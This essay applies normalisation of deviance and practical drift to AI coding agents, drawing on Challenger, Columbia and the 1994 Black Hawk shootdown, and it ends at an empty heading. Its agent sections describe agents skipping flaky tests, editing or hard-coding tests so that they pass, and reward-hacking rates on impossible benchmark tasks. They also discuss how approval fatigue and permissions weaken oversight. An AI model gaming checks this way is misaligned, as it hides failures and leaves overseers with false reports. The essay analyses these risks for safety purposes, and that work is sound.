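# Practical drift and normalisation of deviance when organisations tolerate AI agents' workarounds

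## Agents, procedures and workarounds

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for how a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard after repeating it without disaster. She took the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Scott Snook used "practical drift" for the slow separation of local practice from written procedure, an idea he took from a friendly-fire shootdown of two American helicopters. Sidney Dekker, who like Vaughan and Snook wrote about people, later described "drift into failure", in which an organisation moves towards an accident through small steps that each look reasonable.

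Organisations are giving AI agents a growing share of their work, especially in software development. An agent that meets a failing test, a blocked tool or a slow approval step sometimes works around it, and the result usually looks like success. The question is whether an organisation that tolerates these workarounds can lose its safety margins without anyone deciding to give them up.

### How an agent works and what limits it

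An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a database. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model picks an action, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as complete. According to a count they cite, 22 to 29 per cent of about 128,000 active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showed traces of coding agents by February 2026.

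The model only produces text. The program around it, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the "harness", turns some of that text into actions and returns the results as text. This exchange is much the same whether the harness deletes a file or runs a test. An agent's abilities therefore depend on what the harness will carry out.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is one example. According to *Permission modes*, part of the product's current documentation, the agent in Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, now the built-in default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Users can add deny rules, which block particular tools in every mode. Separately from these modes and rules, a sandbox restricts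 which files and network addresses an action can reach once it runs.

A procedure is a written or built-in rule for how to do a task, including permissions, reviews and limits on access. Some of a coding agent's procedures are much easier to breach than others. An instruction such as "do not modify the tests" is only text in the model's input, so the agent can break it by editing the tests anyway. An approval prompt halts the run until a person answers, but people who click "approve" all day may stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this approval fatigue. A network limit blocks access whatever the model writes, unless a permitted route leads to the same destination. An automated test lets a change through when it passes, but an agent that can edit the test can make it pass whether or not the code works. Human review usually comes last, and a reviewer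 who sees that every test has passed may check the change less carefully.

### A disabled test

Suppose a team runs an online shop. Every proposed change is tested automatically, and a failing test blocks the change. One test checks that a customer who clicks "pay" twice is charged only once. This test is flaky, meaning that it passes and fails on different runs of the same code. The team asks a coding agent to add gift cards. The agent gets every other test to pass, but this one fails, then fails again on a rerun, and the agent marks it "skip". The test run now passes, a developer merges the change, and the release works. A week later somebody notices the skip mark, remembers how much trouble the test used to cause, and leaves the test disabled.

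Skipping tests is one of many workarounds. *TDFlow* (2025), a paper on a system that writes code to pass tests, also lists changing a test's input data, narrowing the set of tests that run, and hard-coding the value a test expects.

How readily agents do such things depends a good deal on the set-up. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests of existing coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. They told the agents to put the specification first and not to change the tests, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of one set of these impossible tasks. When the researchers gave it a way to stop and flag the problem for a human, the figure fell to 9 per cent, though the same option lowered the rate much less for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Rates have changed since those 2025 models. *Reward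 Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, gives a rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, and 20 per cent with an instruction against shortcuts.

In everyday projects, agents may well be more careful with tests than people are. Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged changes in 391 Java projects. Within the same project, and at equal size, changes with agent involvement deleted tests less often than changes without it (odds ratios between 0.51 and 0.77, where 1 would mean no difference). The count may miss the worst attempts because it includes only changes that developers accepted. Still, the shop's story should not be taken as typical of agents, and people were doing the same thing before agents arrived. For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, Habchi, Haben and colleagues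 (2021) interviewed 14 software practitioners about flaky tests. Five mentioned ignoring some of them, and four mentioned removing some permanently.

### Four things that look alike

From outside, the shop's manager sees green tests and a working release. Several different histories could lie behind that.

Some differences between runs are random. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on testing agents, treats this variability as a normal property of the technology. Two runs of the gift-card task might arrange the code differently and both stay within the rules.

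An honest error is a failed attempt to follow the procedure. For example, an agent might change a setting to make the tests run faster and accidentally drop the payment test. The test is missing, just as it would be if the agent had removed it as a workaround, but it wasn't blocking the agent's work.

A workaround is a way of finishing a task that departs from the procedure, usually because the procedure blocks or slows the task. In *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) similarly define workarounds as behaviour that may differ from what the organisation prescribes or intends, and that gets past a real or perceived hindrance to reach a goal. This definition can also apply to software. An engineer can see from the log that the payment test was holding up the task and that the skip mark got the task past it, without deciding what, if anything,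 the model intended.

The organisation knows of some workarounds and leaves them in place. Only these can become normal in Vaughan's sense, because normalisation is a change in what a group accepts, and a group cannot accept something none of its members has noticed. An unnoticed skip mark may do just as much damage, but it is a hidden fault that the team might be appalled to find.

Sorting real cases into these categories is hard. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding agents and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38 per cent of the episodes, misread the request in 27 per cent and written faulty code in 18 per cent (an episode could count under more than one heading). The 38 per cent figure does not measure workarounds, because it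 includes agents that ignored a request to reuse an existing to-do list when nothing blocked the task. A more important limitation is that the study could count an episode only if the developer objected in the conversation, so it misses tolerated workarounds, which developers saw and let pass without comment.

A tolerated workaround also differs from a written exception, which someone has decided to make. Nobody at the shop made such a decision about the payment test. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes an agent at Google that proposes repairs when tests fail. Written filters keep it from attempting repairs on tests already known to be flaky or on changes of more than 1,000 lines. The filters came from manual evaluation and developers' feedback, and a later engineer can look one up, ask whether its reason still holds, and remove it.

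### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers describe the gap between rules and practice as one between work as imagined and work as done. In *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, Hollnagel (2017) defines work as imagined as the assumptions people hold about how they or others should work. Work as done is what actually happens. Hollnagel argues that nobody can prescribe work precisely, even in principle, because a prescription presupposes conditions as well as actions, and the conditions keep changing. The problem is greatest when the people who write a procedure are far from where the work is done and get little feedback from it.

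The shop's rule fits this description. "Every test must pass before a merge" assumes that tests fail only when the code is wrong. The payment test also fails for other reasons, so a developer or agent who follows the rule strictly may be unable to merge correct code for an afternoon. This leaves a gap between rule and practice, which may or may not be dangerous. Hollnagel would try to find out what shapes the work and then keep its variation within acceptable limits, rather than force practice back to the rule or rewrite the rule to match practice.

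Hospitals provide the clearest evidence of why people work around rules, because researchers have watched them do it there. Debono and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of nurses and found that one of the most common causes was a technology or policy that did not fit how the work was done. In one study, nurses typed in the seven-digit number on a patient's wristband instead of scanning it as required, because typing was quicker than wheeling the medication cart into the room or because the barcode did not scan reliably. Time pressure and missing equipment were also frequent causes. Laziness was rarely mentioned, and most of these nurses were trying to get care to patients on time.

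Other causes were social. Nurses wanted to look competent, avoided confrontations with doctors, and took problems to colleagues they were close to, who could not always fix them. Senior staff passed workarounds on to juniors. "Working around problems is just part of my job," one nurse told researchers. Each workaround also hid the underlying problem from the hospital, which then had less reason to fix it.

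Evidence of harm from workarounds is limited. Most of the studies in the review proposed effects without measuring them. One exception linked failure to check a patient's identity with errors in giving intravenous medication. Several studies suggested a benefit to patient safety, but none measured one.

### Barriers, and why good results can continue

A barrier is a check or limit, such as a review, a backup or a network restriction, that stops an error from becoming harm. The safety margin is the distance between how people run a system and the point at which it would cause harm. Several independent barriers often provide this margin.

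The safety margin can shrink without anyone noticing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one release in twenty contains a fault that would charge customers twice. Three barriers can catch it: the payment test, the human reviewer, and a trial release to a few customers during which the team watches for duplicate payments. Each misses one such fault in ten, independently of the others. The chance that a release does harm is then 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 20,000. Without the payment test, it is one in 2,000. The risk is ten times higher, but a team that releases once a week would wait about 38 years, on average, for its first double charge, and until then its record would be as clean as if it had kept the test.

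Two things could make this worse. The barriers may not be independent. If the reviewer reads payment code closely only when a payment test has failed, marking that test as skipped also weakens the review. The team may also move from one release a week to as many as twenty a day with agents writing the code, and it would then reach 2,000 releases in a little over three months.

A flaky test can still be a barrier to real faults. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) examined 10,000 builds of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser, and found that tests that were flaky at some point revealed more than a third of all regression faults, that is, faults in things that had worked before. Chromium's own system uses a milder workaround than a skip mark. It reruns a failing test up to five times and stops the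 build only if every rerun fails, so the test still catches a persistent fault but can miss an intermittent one. The shop's double charge could easily be intermittent. When Habchi and colleagues asked about flaky tests, one interviewee described a case that had turned out to be a real memory fault, discovered after a customer complained.

Tang and colleagues found something similar in live work with agents. In 90.5 per cent of their episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and the system was not damaged. Where the logs showed how a problem ended, the agent had fixed it only after the developer objected in 91 per cent of cases. The developers' oversight had kept the rate of damage low, so an organisation would be wrong to treat that rate as proof that developers could stop watching.

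### Which parts of the theories could apply to agents

Vaughan, Snook and Dekker were explaining groups of people who share a culture and interpret rules together. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stress that normalisation of deviance does not require wrongdoers, since it arises from an organisation's structure and the culture it sustains. They study the companies that build AI, which employ people, so the theory transfers fairly directly. It is harder to apply to agents. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, look for principles from organisation science for designing reliable agents, but a principle that helps to design an agent does not necessarily explain how its behaviour changes over time.

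Of the causes behind the nurses' workarounds, the blocked task most plausibly applies to agents. GPT-5's shortcuts became much rarer once it had another option, which is roughly what one would expect if the block was causing them. A block does not always produce a workaround, though. Bai and Ding (2026), in *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, studied 120 simulated runs of twelve healthcare tasks and found that agents under heavier disruption relied less on their own recovery and more on people. The social causes seem less applicable, because an agent has no standing on the ward to protect and no senior colleague teaches it workarounds.

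Habit is the most doubtful part of the comparison. A nurse remembers skipping a check a hundred times without harm, but an agent that skips a test in a hundred separate sessions may start each one from the same state and so never get used to skipping it. Its behaviour can drift only if the change is carried forward by further training, a stored note, or skip marks that earlier agents left in the code and later ones read. Within one long task, earlier steps can remain in the model's input and influence later ones, but a change within a single run is little evidence of what the organisation accepts. The shop's developers remember the last release and talk to each other, so they can get used to a missing test whether an agent or a colleague switched it off.

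## 1986 to 1996: How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Seals in a joint of the right-hand booster rocket had failed, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had been finding damage to seals of this kind for more than four years. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, responded by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan tried to explain how people who believed they were following the rules could have done this.

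### The joint and its damage

Each booster was a stack of steel cases packed with solid fuel. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between cases, and a layer of putty kept the heat off them. The designers expected the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal parts, with the secondary ring as a backup. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle, and nobody expected hot gas to touch any of the rings.

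A pressure test in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint bent away from each other, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work once pressure had built up. It changed the joint's rating from "1R" (R for redundant) to "1", which meant that a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the requirement in March 1983. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but the worst cases.

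The first damage in flight had appeared by then. After the second mission, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody raised this at any level of the review before the third mission. The next erosion in a joint between cases came in February 1984, on flight 41-B, and this time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. On 30 March NASA agreed at its top-level review to fly again, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", and the next shuttle launched a week later.

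After that the damage became common. In the commission's table of flights, hot gas eroded or heated at least one ring on two of the first nine missions and on 12 of the next 15. A safety test was partly responsible. Before each flight, technicians forced air into the joint to check that the rings sealed, and they raised the pressure so that putty could not hide a leak. The stronger blast also made more holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through them. As the test pressure on the nozzle joint went up in two stages, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the joint had passed its test.

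In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the primary ring in two of the joints between cases, and in one of them heat reached the secondary ring. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in its briefing for the next flight. The damage was worse on flight 51-B in April. A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring lost 0.032 inches but held.

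Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, then imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had fixed the problem or given a good reason why it would not recur. He waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that sealed, and that this one had failed to seal because the leak test had been too weak to expose the fault. He thought a stronger test would catch the next one, so the limit did not need to change. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was suspect too.

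### Five steps and three causes

Vaughan found a recurring sequence. A signal of potential danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged that the risk had grown, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle launched. All five steps occurred in the two months after flight 41-B. The launch itself then became evidence, because damage that a shuttle had survived counted as normal the next time.

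Vaughan's later chapter *System Effects* gives three reasons why this seemed sensible to the people doing it, starting with the culture of the group that worked on the boosters. The shuttle was an experimental craft, and something unexpected happened on every mission, so one more anomaly was not alarming. The signals were also hard to read. Some were mixed, as when the two flights after August 1984 came back with undamaged rings, which suggested that the problem was under control. Others were weak. Engineers blamed the damage in January 1985 on cold from Florida's worst temperature change on record, which they did not expect to see again. Later in 1985 damage was so frequent that it became routine, and the engineers took the pattern to mean that the joint was behaving as predicted.

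The second cause is what Vaughan calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for funding each year and had promised frequent, affordable flights, so its staff had come to see meeting schedules and controlling costs as part of good engineering. NASA stopped flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay them to fully analyse a vague problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Following every procedure also made staff confident that they had done all they could for safety.

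Her third cause is structural secrecy, in which division of labour, reporting lines and dependence on other people's analysis keep those responsible for oversight from seeing how serious a problem is, even though no one is hiding it. Before each launch, a four-level Flight Readiness Review passed engineering judgements up from the contractor to headquarters, and each level relied on the analysis from below. In February 1985, Thiokol's analysis of the cold-weather damage filled 18 pages at a lower level but only one at the top. The one-page version listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. NASA's safety staff could not make up for this because they depended on the agency for funds and had no means to run tests that might contradict the engineers.

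The record does not fit this third cause perfectly. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every known case of damage and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch, so at least some people at headquarters had the facts. Vaughan argues that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and had come to see it as low-risk, but the Commission found that those who made the final decision did not know the recent history. The August briefing may not have reached everyone who approved the January launch, so Vaughan's claim looks too strong.

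### Were the managers calculating?

*Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) argues against the view that managers knew the joint was dangerous and gambled on it to keep to the schedule. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" model, a term from Kagan and Scholz, in which managers break rules whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. The two explanations call for different remedies, because heavier penalties should deter managers who weigh gains against penalties but will do little to deter those who see nothing wrong in what they are doing.

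She accepts that some decision-makers weigh costs against harm, and notes that Ford executives left documents comparing the cost of redesigning the Pinto with the value of the lives a redesign would save. But another researcher, Grabosky, examined 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

Some of the evidence about NASA favours the calculating view. Headquarters signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch, and two NASA officials said in interviews that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection with the flight. He told the commission that people in the programme had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". The managers also did not follow every rule. NASA required launch constraints to be reported to the next level of management, and the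 July 1985 constraint apparently never was.

The surviving records from Marshall mostly give technical reasons for believing that the danger was small. They are not comparable to the Pinto memo, because managers have to believe a danger is real before they can knowingly trade safety for other goals. The technical reasons were poor. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to treating partial erosion as a safety margin. Allinson, whose criticisms of Vaughan appear below, quotes Feynman's comparison with a bridge: if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed to crack. But managers can sincerely believe a bad argument, especially one that lets them keep to their schedule, and Vaughan's account of why NASA accepted erosion between 1981 and 1985 is the more convincing one.

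### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, and the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. As with the O-rings, the design did not allow for foam strikes, but the shuttle had survived many of them, and managers had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA's engineering experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger anomaly. Staff had a reassuring label, "in-family", for anything that resembled what they had seen before.

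In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier foam losses from the same place, and let the deadline for corrective action slip until after Columbia's flight. When engineers asked for satellite pictures of Columbia's wing, managers refused. The engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe.

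The board's support for Vaughan is not independent. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recounts joining the investigation's staff, and *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, states that she largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents. Like Vaughan's own work, that chapter rejects Feynman's description of the O-ring decisions as "a kind of Russian roulette", on the ground that NASA's staff did not think they were risking disaster. The board does add a second set of facts, which other investigators examined with her, and it found a difference between the accidents. Before Challenger, worried engineers had left a trail of memos. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life". The board found no such trail of growing concern about foam.

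### The night before the launch

The strongest evidence for Vaughan's critics comes from the evening before Challenger's launch. The forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch, and Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay. Thirty-four people in three places discussed the recommendation by telephone for two and a half hours. Mulloy challenged the engineers' reasoning, and Thiokol's managers left the call to confer. They then voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. The joint was at 31°F (−1°C) at launch. The managers had looked only at earlier flights with damage, which showed no clear link to cold. When the Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights, it found O-ring trouble on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

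In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) protests that nobody can call this a routine decision. He accuses her of making the disaster look inevitable and so excusing the people who chose it. He points out that she herself describes senior officials deliberately weakening the safety system, and asks how that can be part of the banality of office life. He adds that NASA dropped the escape rockets from the design, told the crew nothing about the engineers' warnings, and picked the riskiest of four booster designs.

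His last point is overstated. NASA's evaluators did rank Thiokol fourth for design and development, but they placed it joint second on technical merit overall and praised the double O-ring for making the joint more reliable. He is more persuasive on the telephone conference. Even the Columbia board, in the chapter that Vaughan largely wrote, called a reassessment on the eve of launch unprecedented. It argued that people with no procedure for the occasion fell back on the habits of the formal reviews, which may well be true. But they had heard a clear warning from the engineers who knew the joint best, and they could have waited. Normalisation explains why the warning sounded weak to them, but it does not show that they had no choice, and the board insisted that individuals remained accountable.

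### What counts as accepting an agent's workaround

Vaughan writes in *NASA Revisited* that theories travel by analogy, and that how far two cases correspond is an empirical question. The closest match at NASA to a company's coding agents is the O-ring. Both are components that behave in ways their users did not plan for, and people can get used to that behaviour without the component having a culture of its own. The company's developers and managers correspond to the engineers. Unlike an O-ring, an agent can interfere with its own inspection, as it does when it skips a test.

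Vaughan's first step therefore cannot be taken for granted. NASA usually recovered its boosters, took the joints apart and measured the damage to a thousandth of an inch, whereas the online shop in the earlier example learned of its disabled payment test only because somebody happened to notice the skip mark. A team that doesn't routinely check how an agent got its tests to pass may receive no signal.

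The formal acknowledgement and the review are often missing too. Normalisation can happen without them, since nobody at NASA reviewed the first eroded ring before the next flight and the formal acceptances came later. But their absence leaves an investigator with less evidence. NASA's reviews gave people false confidence, but they also left a written argument that put maximum erosion at 0.090 inches, which someone could have checked against the 0.171 inches found on flight 51-B. Agents' workarounds are more like the foam than the O-rings in this respect, because a team that tolerates a skip mark leaves no such figure to check.

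Structural secrecy seems to carry over easily to organisations that use AI agents, because a developer reads the agent's summary, a manager reads the developer's, and detail is lost each time, as it was between the 18 pages and the one. At NASA, though, the engineers at the bottom knew about the damage. If an agent reports that all tests pass and nobody opens the log, nobody at any level knows about the workaround, so better communication between them would not help.

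NASA's formal acceptance of O-ring damage is the hardest step to match in software teams. These teams leave at least three kinds of trace that might serve as an equivalent: a merged change, a closed alert and an unchanged permission.

A merged change usually has a developer's approval, which resembles a signature at a readiness review. The Columbia board thought that NASA's system of collecting everyone's signature in effect made no one accountable. An approval on a large change has the same weakness, because the reviewer may never have seen the one line that disables the payment test. The approval is much better evidence that the reviewer accepted that line if they commented on it, or if they had objected to a similar line before and now let this one through.

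A closed alert can also mislead by recording an acceptance that the responsible manager never gave. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, though the repair was unfinished. Asked why, Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, answered: "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy, the responsible manager, testified that he had refused, but on 23 January 1986 the staff who ran the system marked the problem closed anyway. As a result, the launch constraint did not come up in the review for Challenger's last flight. The same could happen to a software team if an alert expires after 30 days or if the agent has permission to close it.

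An unchanged permission is the weakest evidence that an organisation has accepted a risk, because leaving it in place takes no action. Before each launch, someone at NASA had to waive the constraint again or ground the shuttle. A shop that releases code twenty times a day has no such decision point unless it creates one, so an agent can keep its permission to edit tests for months without anyone deciding that it should. The strength of the evidence depends on whether the person who controls the permission knew how the agent had used it. If the shop's manager learns about the disabled payment test and the agent can still edit tests a month later, it is fair to say that the manager has accepted the risk. Until then, the manager may not know that the agent can edit tests.

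## 1994 to 2000: How practice left procedure before the Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The sky was clear, and an American radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Almost two years of investigation produced no culprit. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook completed his explanation of the accident with practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". The fighter pilots, helicopter pilots and radar controllers had each settled into their own way of working, and hardly anyone knew how badly these practices fitted together, whereas NASA's engineers had known about the O-ring damage and discussed it in formal reviews.

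### Three groups in one airspace

To protect Kurdish refugees after the Gulf War, the United States and its allies closed the airspace north of the 36th parallel to Iraqi aircraft, in an operation they called Provide Comfort. Its crews had flown for more than 1,000 days, and over 50,000 hours, without a major accident, according to the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

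F-15s entered the no-fly zone first each day to search it for hostile aircraft. The Black Hawks belonged to an Army unit at a different base, and mostly carried people and supplies to Zakhu, a village just inside Iraq. A radar aircraft called an AWACS directed air traffic, with one controller for aircraft on their way to and from the zone and another for aircraft inside it. AWACS crews came from Oklahoma for about 30 days at a time, and the crew on duty during the shootdown was working together for the first time. The fighters and helicopters had separate chains of command that met only near the top, which made structural secrecy likely.

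That morning the helicopters stopped at Zakhu and then told the en-route controller that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. The controller didn't know what "Lima" meant, didn't look it up, and thought the helicopters were still near the border. Mountains then hid them from radar, and their symbol disappeared from the AWACS screens. The surveillance officer placed an arrow on a colleague's screen to ask about them, but the colleague did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds.

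The F-15s arrived about an hour after the helicopters. The lead pilot picked up something low and slow on his radar and reported it twice. The AWACS crew first answered that the spot was clear, then that they had a contact there too. They never said it might be friendly. Each pilot made one pass to look. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and took the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", and later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The pilots fired about ten minutes after entering the zone.

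### A local reason for each departure

Coalition aircraft carried a device that answered an electronic query with a code, so that other aircraft could recognise them as friendly. One of these codes was supposed to be set to 42 outside the zone and 52 inside it. The Black Hawks were still using 42 inside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did the same and that nobody had told them it was wrong.

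The helicopters had also stayed on the en-route radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them. They used that frequency because the F-15s' radios jumped between frequencies to defeat jamming, and many of the Army's helicopters could not follow them. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model of Accidents*, the operation's commander testified that his staff had presented the en-route frequency to him as a safety measure. A written order did require F-15 pilots to switch to an ordinary radio mode for certain aircraft without the newer equipment, but the list of those aircraft left out Black Hawks. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's later book, adds that one of the two helicopters had a compatible radio. The air headquarters had refused to supply the codes needed to synchronise it, because not every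 Army helicopter had such a radio.

On the AWACS, the en-route controller was supposed to hand over aircraft entering the zone to his colleague, but crews did not normally do this with helicopters. Leveson and colleagues think this habit probably developed because the helicopters usually spent so little time just inside the border that handing them over and back seemed a waste of effort. As a result, nobody had told the controller responsible for the F-15s about the Black Hawks on 14 April.

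The helicopters were not supposed to enter the zone until the F-15s had searched it, but they flew to Zakhu so often that the operation had made an official exception for them. The F-15 pilots never heard about it. The daily schedule listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times. An F-16 squadron leader had obtained the details for his own pilots, who sometimes flew low enough to meet a helicopter. The F-15s did not fly low missions, and their squadron leader did not seek the details. The operation's commander, who flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter schedule in their briefings and assumed that every squadron received it.

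To guard against such gaps, the operation had experienced staff fly with each new AWACS crew on its first mission and explain how people really did things. On the day of the shootdown, one of them was taking a break in the galley and another was napping.

### Snook's four states

Snook's model has two dimensions. The first is coupling, or how directly and quickly one part of a system affects another. Tight coupling leaves little time or slack. On an ordinary day the fighters stayed above 10,000 feet and the helicopters below 400, so the two groups were loosely coupled and a mistake by one rarely affected the other. The second dimension is whether people are guided by the written rules or by the task in front of them. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) describes how an organisation moves through the four combinations, in the order shown here.

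| State | Coupling | What guides action | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Tight | Written rules | Yes |
| Rules in daily use | Loose | Written rules | No |
| Local practice | Loose | The task | Yes |
| Failure | Tight | The task | No |

A state is stable when the way people decide what to do suits the degree to which they depend on each other. Planners design for the worst case, in which every unit relies on the others. They also tend to write too many rules, because nobody wants to be blamed for an accident that a missing rule might have prevented. In daily use, most of the steps prove unnecessary. People have to choose between following the procedure and getting the day's work done, and this strain makes the state unstable.

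Each unit adapts by finding a quicker method that suits its own work, and every day without an accident strengthens the habit. Local practice can last for years because nothing in ordinary work discourages it.

Then something unusual makes the units depend on each other again. The written procedure was meant for this situation, but nobody has been practising it. Each unit acts on its own habits and has to assume that the others are following the written rules, because it has no other guide to what they will do. The units' habits may have been incompatible for years, but the mismatch shows only when they have to act together.

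The shootdown involved several such assumptions. The F-15 pilots had been told repeatedly that no friendly helicopters would be in the zone, which would have been true if everyone had waited for the search. The controller for the zone thought the surveillance officer was tracking unidentified aircraft in his area, but she thought her responsibility ended at the 36th parallel. A command officer on the AWACS expected the pilots to ask him for guidance before attacking, as the rules required.

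After a failure, organisations usually add rules. Bisbey argues that this restarts the cycle with a wider gap between the procedure and the work. The military made hundreds of changes after the shootdown, and in October 1995 an assessment team recommended 166 more. Some changes removed particular mismatches without giving crews more to remember, such as putting the helicopters' flight times in the daily schedule and fitting radios that could reach the fighters.

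### Drift, missing rules and indiscipline

The skipped handover is the clearest example of drift, although Leveson and colleagues found no written procedure for handling helicopters inside the zone. Other departures fit the definition less well. The Black Hawk pilots did not know there were two codes, so they had not slowly abandoned the correct one. The exception to the search rule was official, and the commander knew about the radio frequency.

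*Engineering a Safer World* uses the term "asynchronous evolution" for cases where one part of a system changes without the related changes elsewhere. The term covers more of the case than drift does. When the operation's mission changed in September 1991, an officer who had linked the Army and the Air Force left, and nobody took over his duties. The accident investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever updated the operations plan. The concept also shows why written exceptions are safer than tolerated workarounds only if the people they affect know about them. Somebody had approved the helicopters' early flights, but this did not help the F-15 pilots, who did not know about them.

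Some of the mismatches may not have caused the shootdown. The accident board's president said the fighters got no reply from the helicopters because the code was wrong. GAO disagreed. With the settings the pilots said they used on some of their attempts, the F-15s should have displayed a reply whatever the code, and the AWACS was receiving friendly replies from the helicopters at the time. No one has explained why the fighters received none. Sharing a radio frequency would not have let the F-15 and helicopter pilots talk to each other unless the F-15 pilots had also switched their radios to the ordinary mode.

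Another, simpler explanation is that the pilots were undisciplined. They failed to report the interception to the command officer on the AWACS, as they were required to do for any unidentified aircraft. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's order to break off an interception. The director of operations then told the F-15 representative that the officer's decisions were final. Officials also described to GAO an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, who had made the operation's only previous shootdown and were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later. An Air Force task force, which was judging its own service, attributed the accident to failures by two crews and found no larger problem.

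The accident board's legal adviser thought that reporting to the command officer "may not have been common practice", which would fit Snook's account. But a senior officer had restated the rule only days before, so it had hardly lapsed unnoticed. Drift explains why the pilots met helicopters they did not expect better than it explains why they fired so quickly. According to the mission director, the pilots had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel, and still catch the helicopters before they left the zone.

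Bisbey found in 2014 that nobody had studied practical drift directly, and that everything known about it came from looking back at accidents. Accidents are a poor sample because they cannot show how many organisations drift for years without harm, or notice a mismatch in time. Snook's model is therefore better at explaining how a danger can stay hidden than at predicting when it will appear.

### Three agents and a rollback

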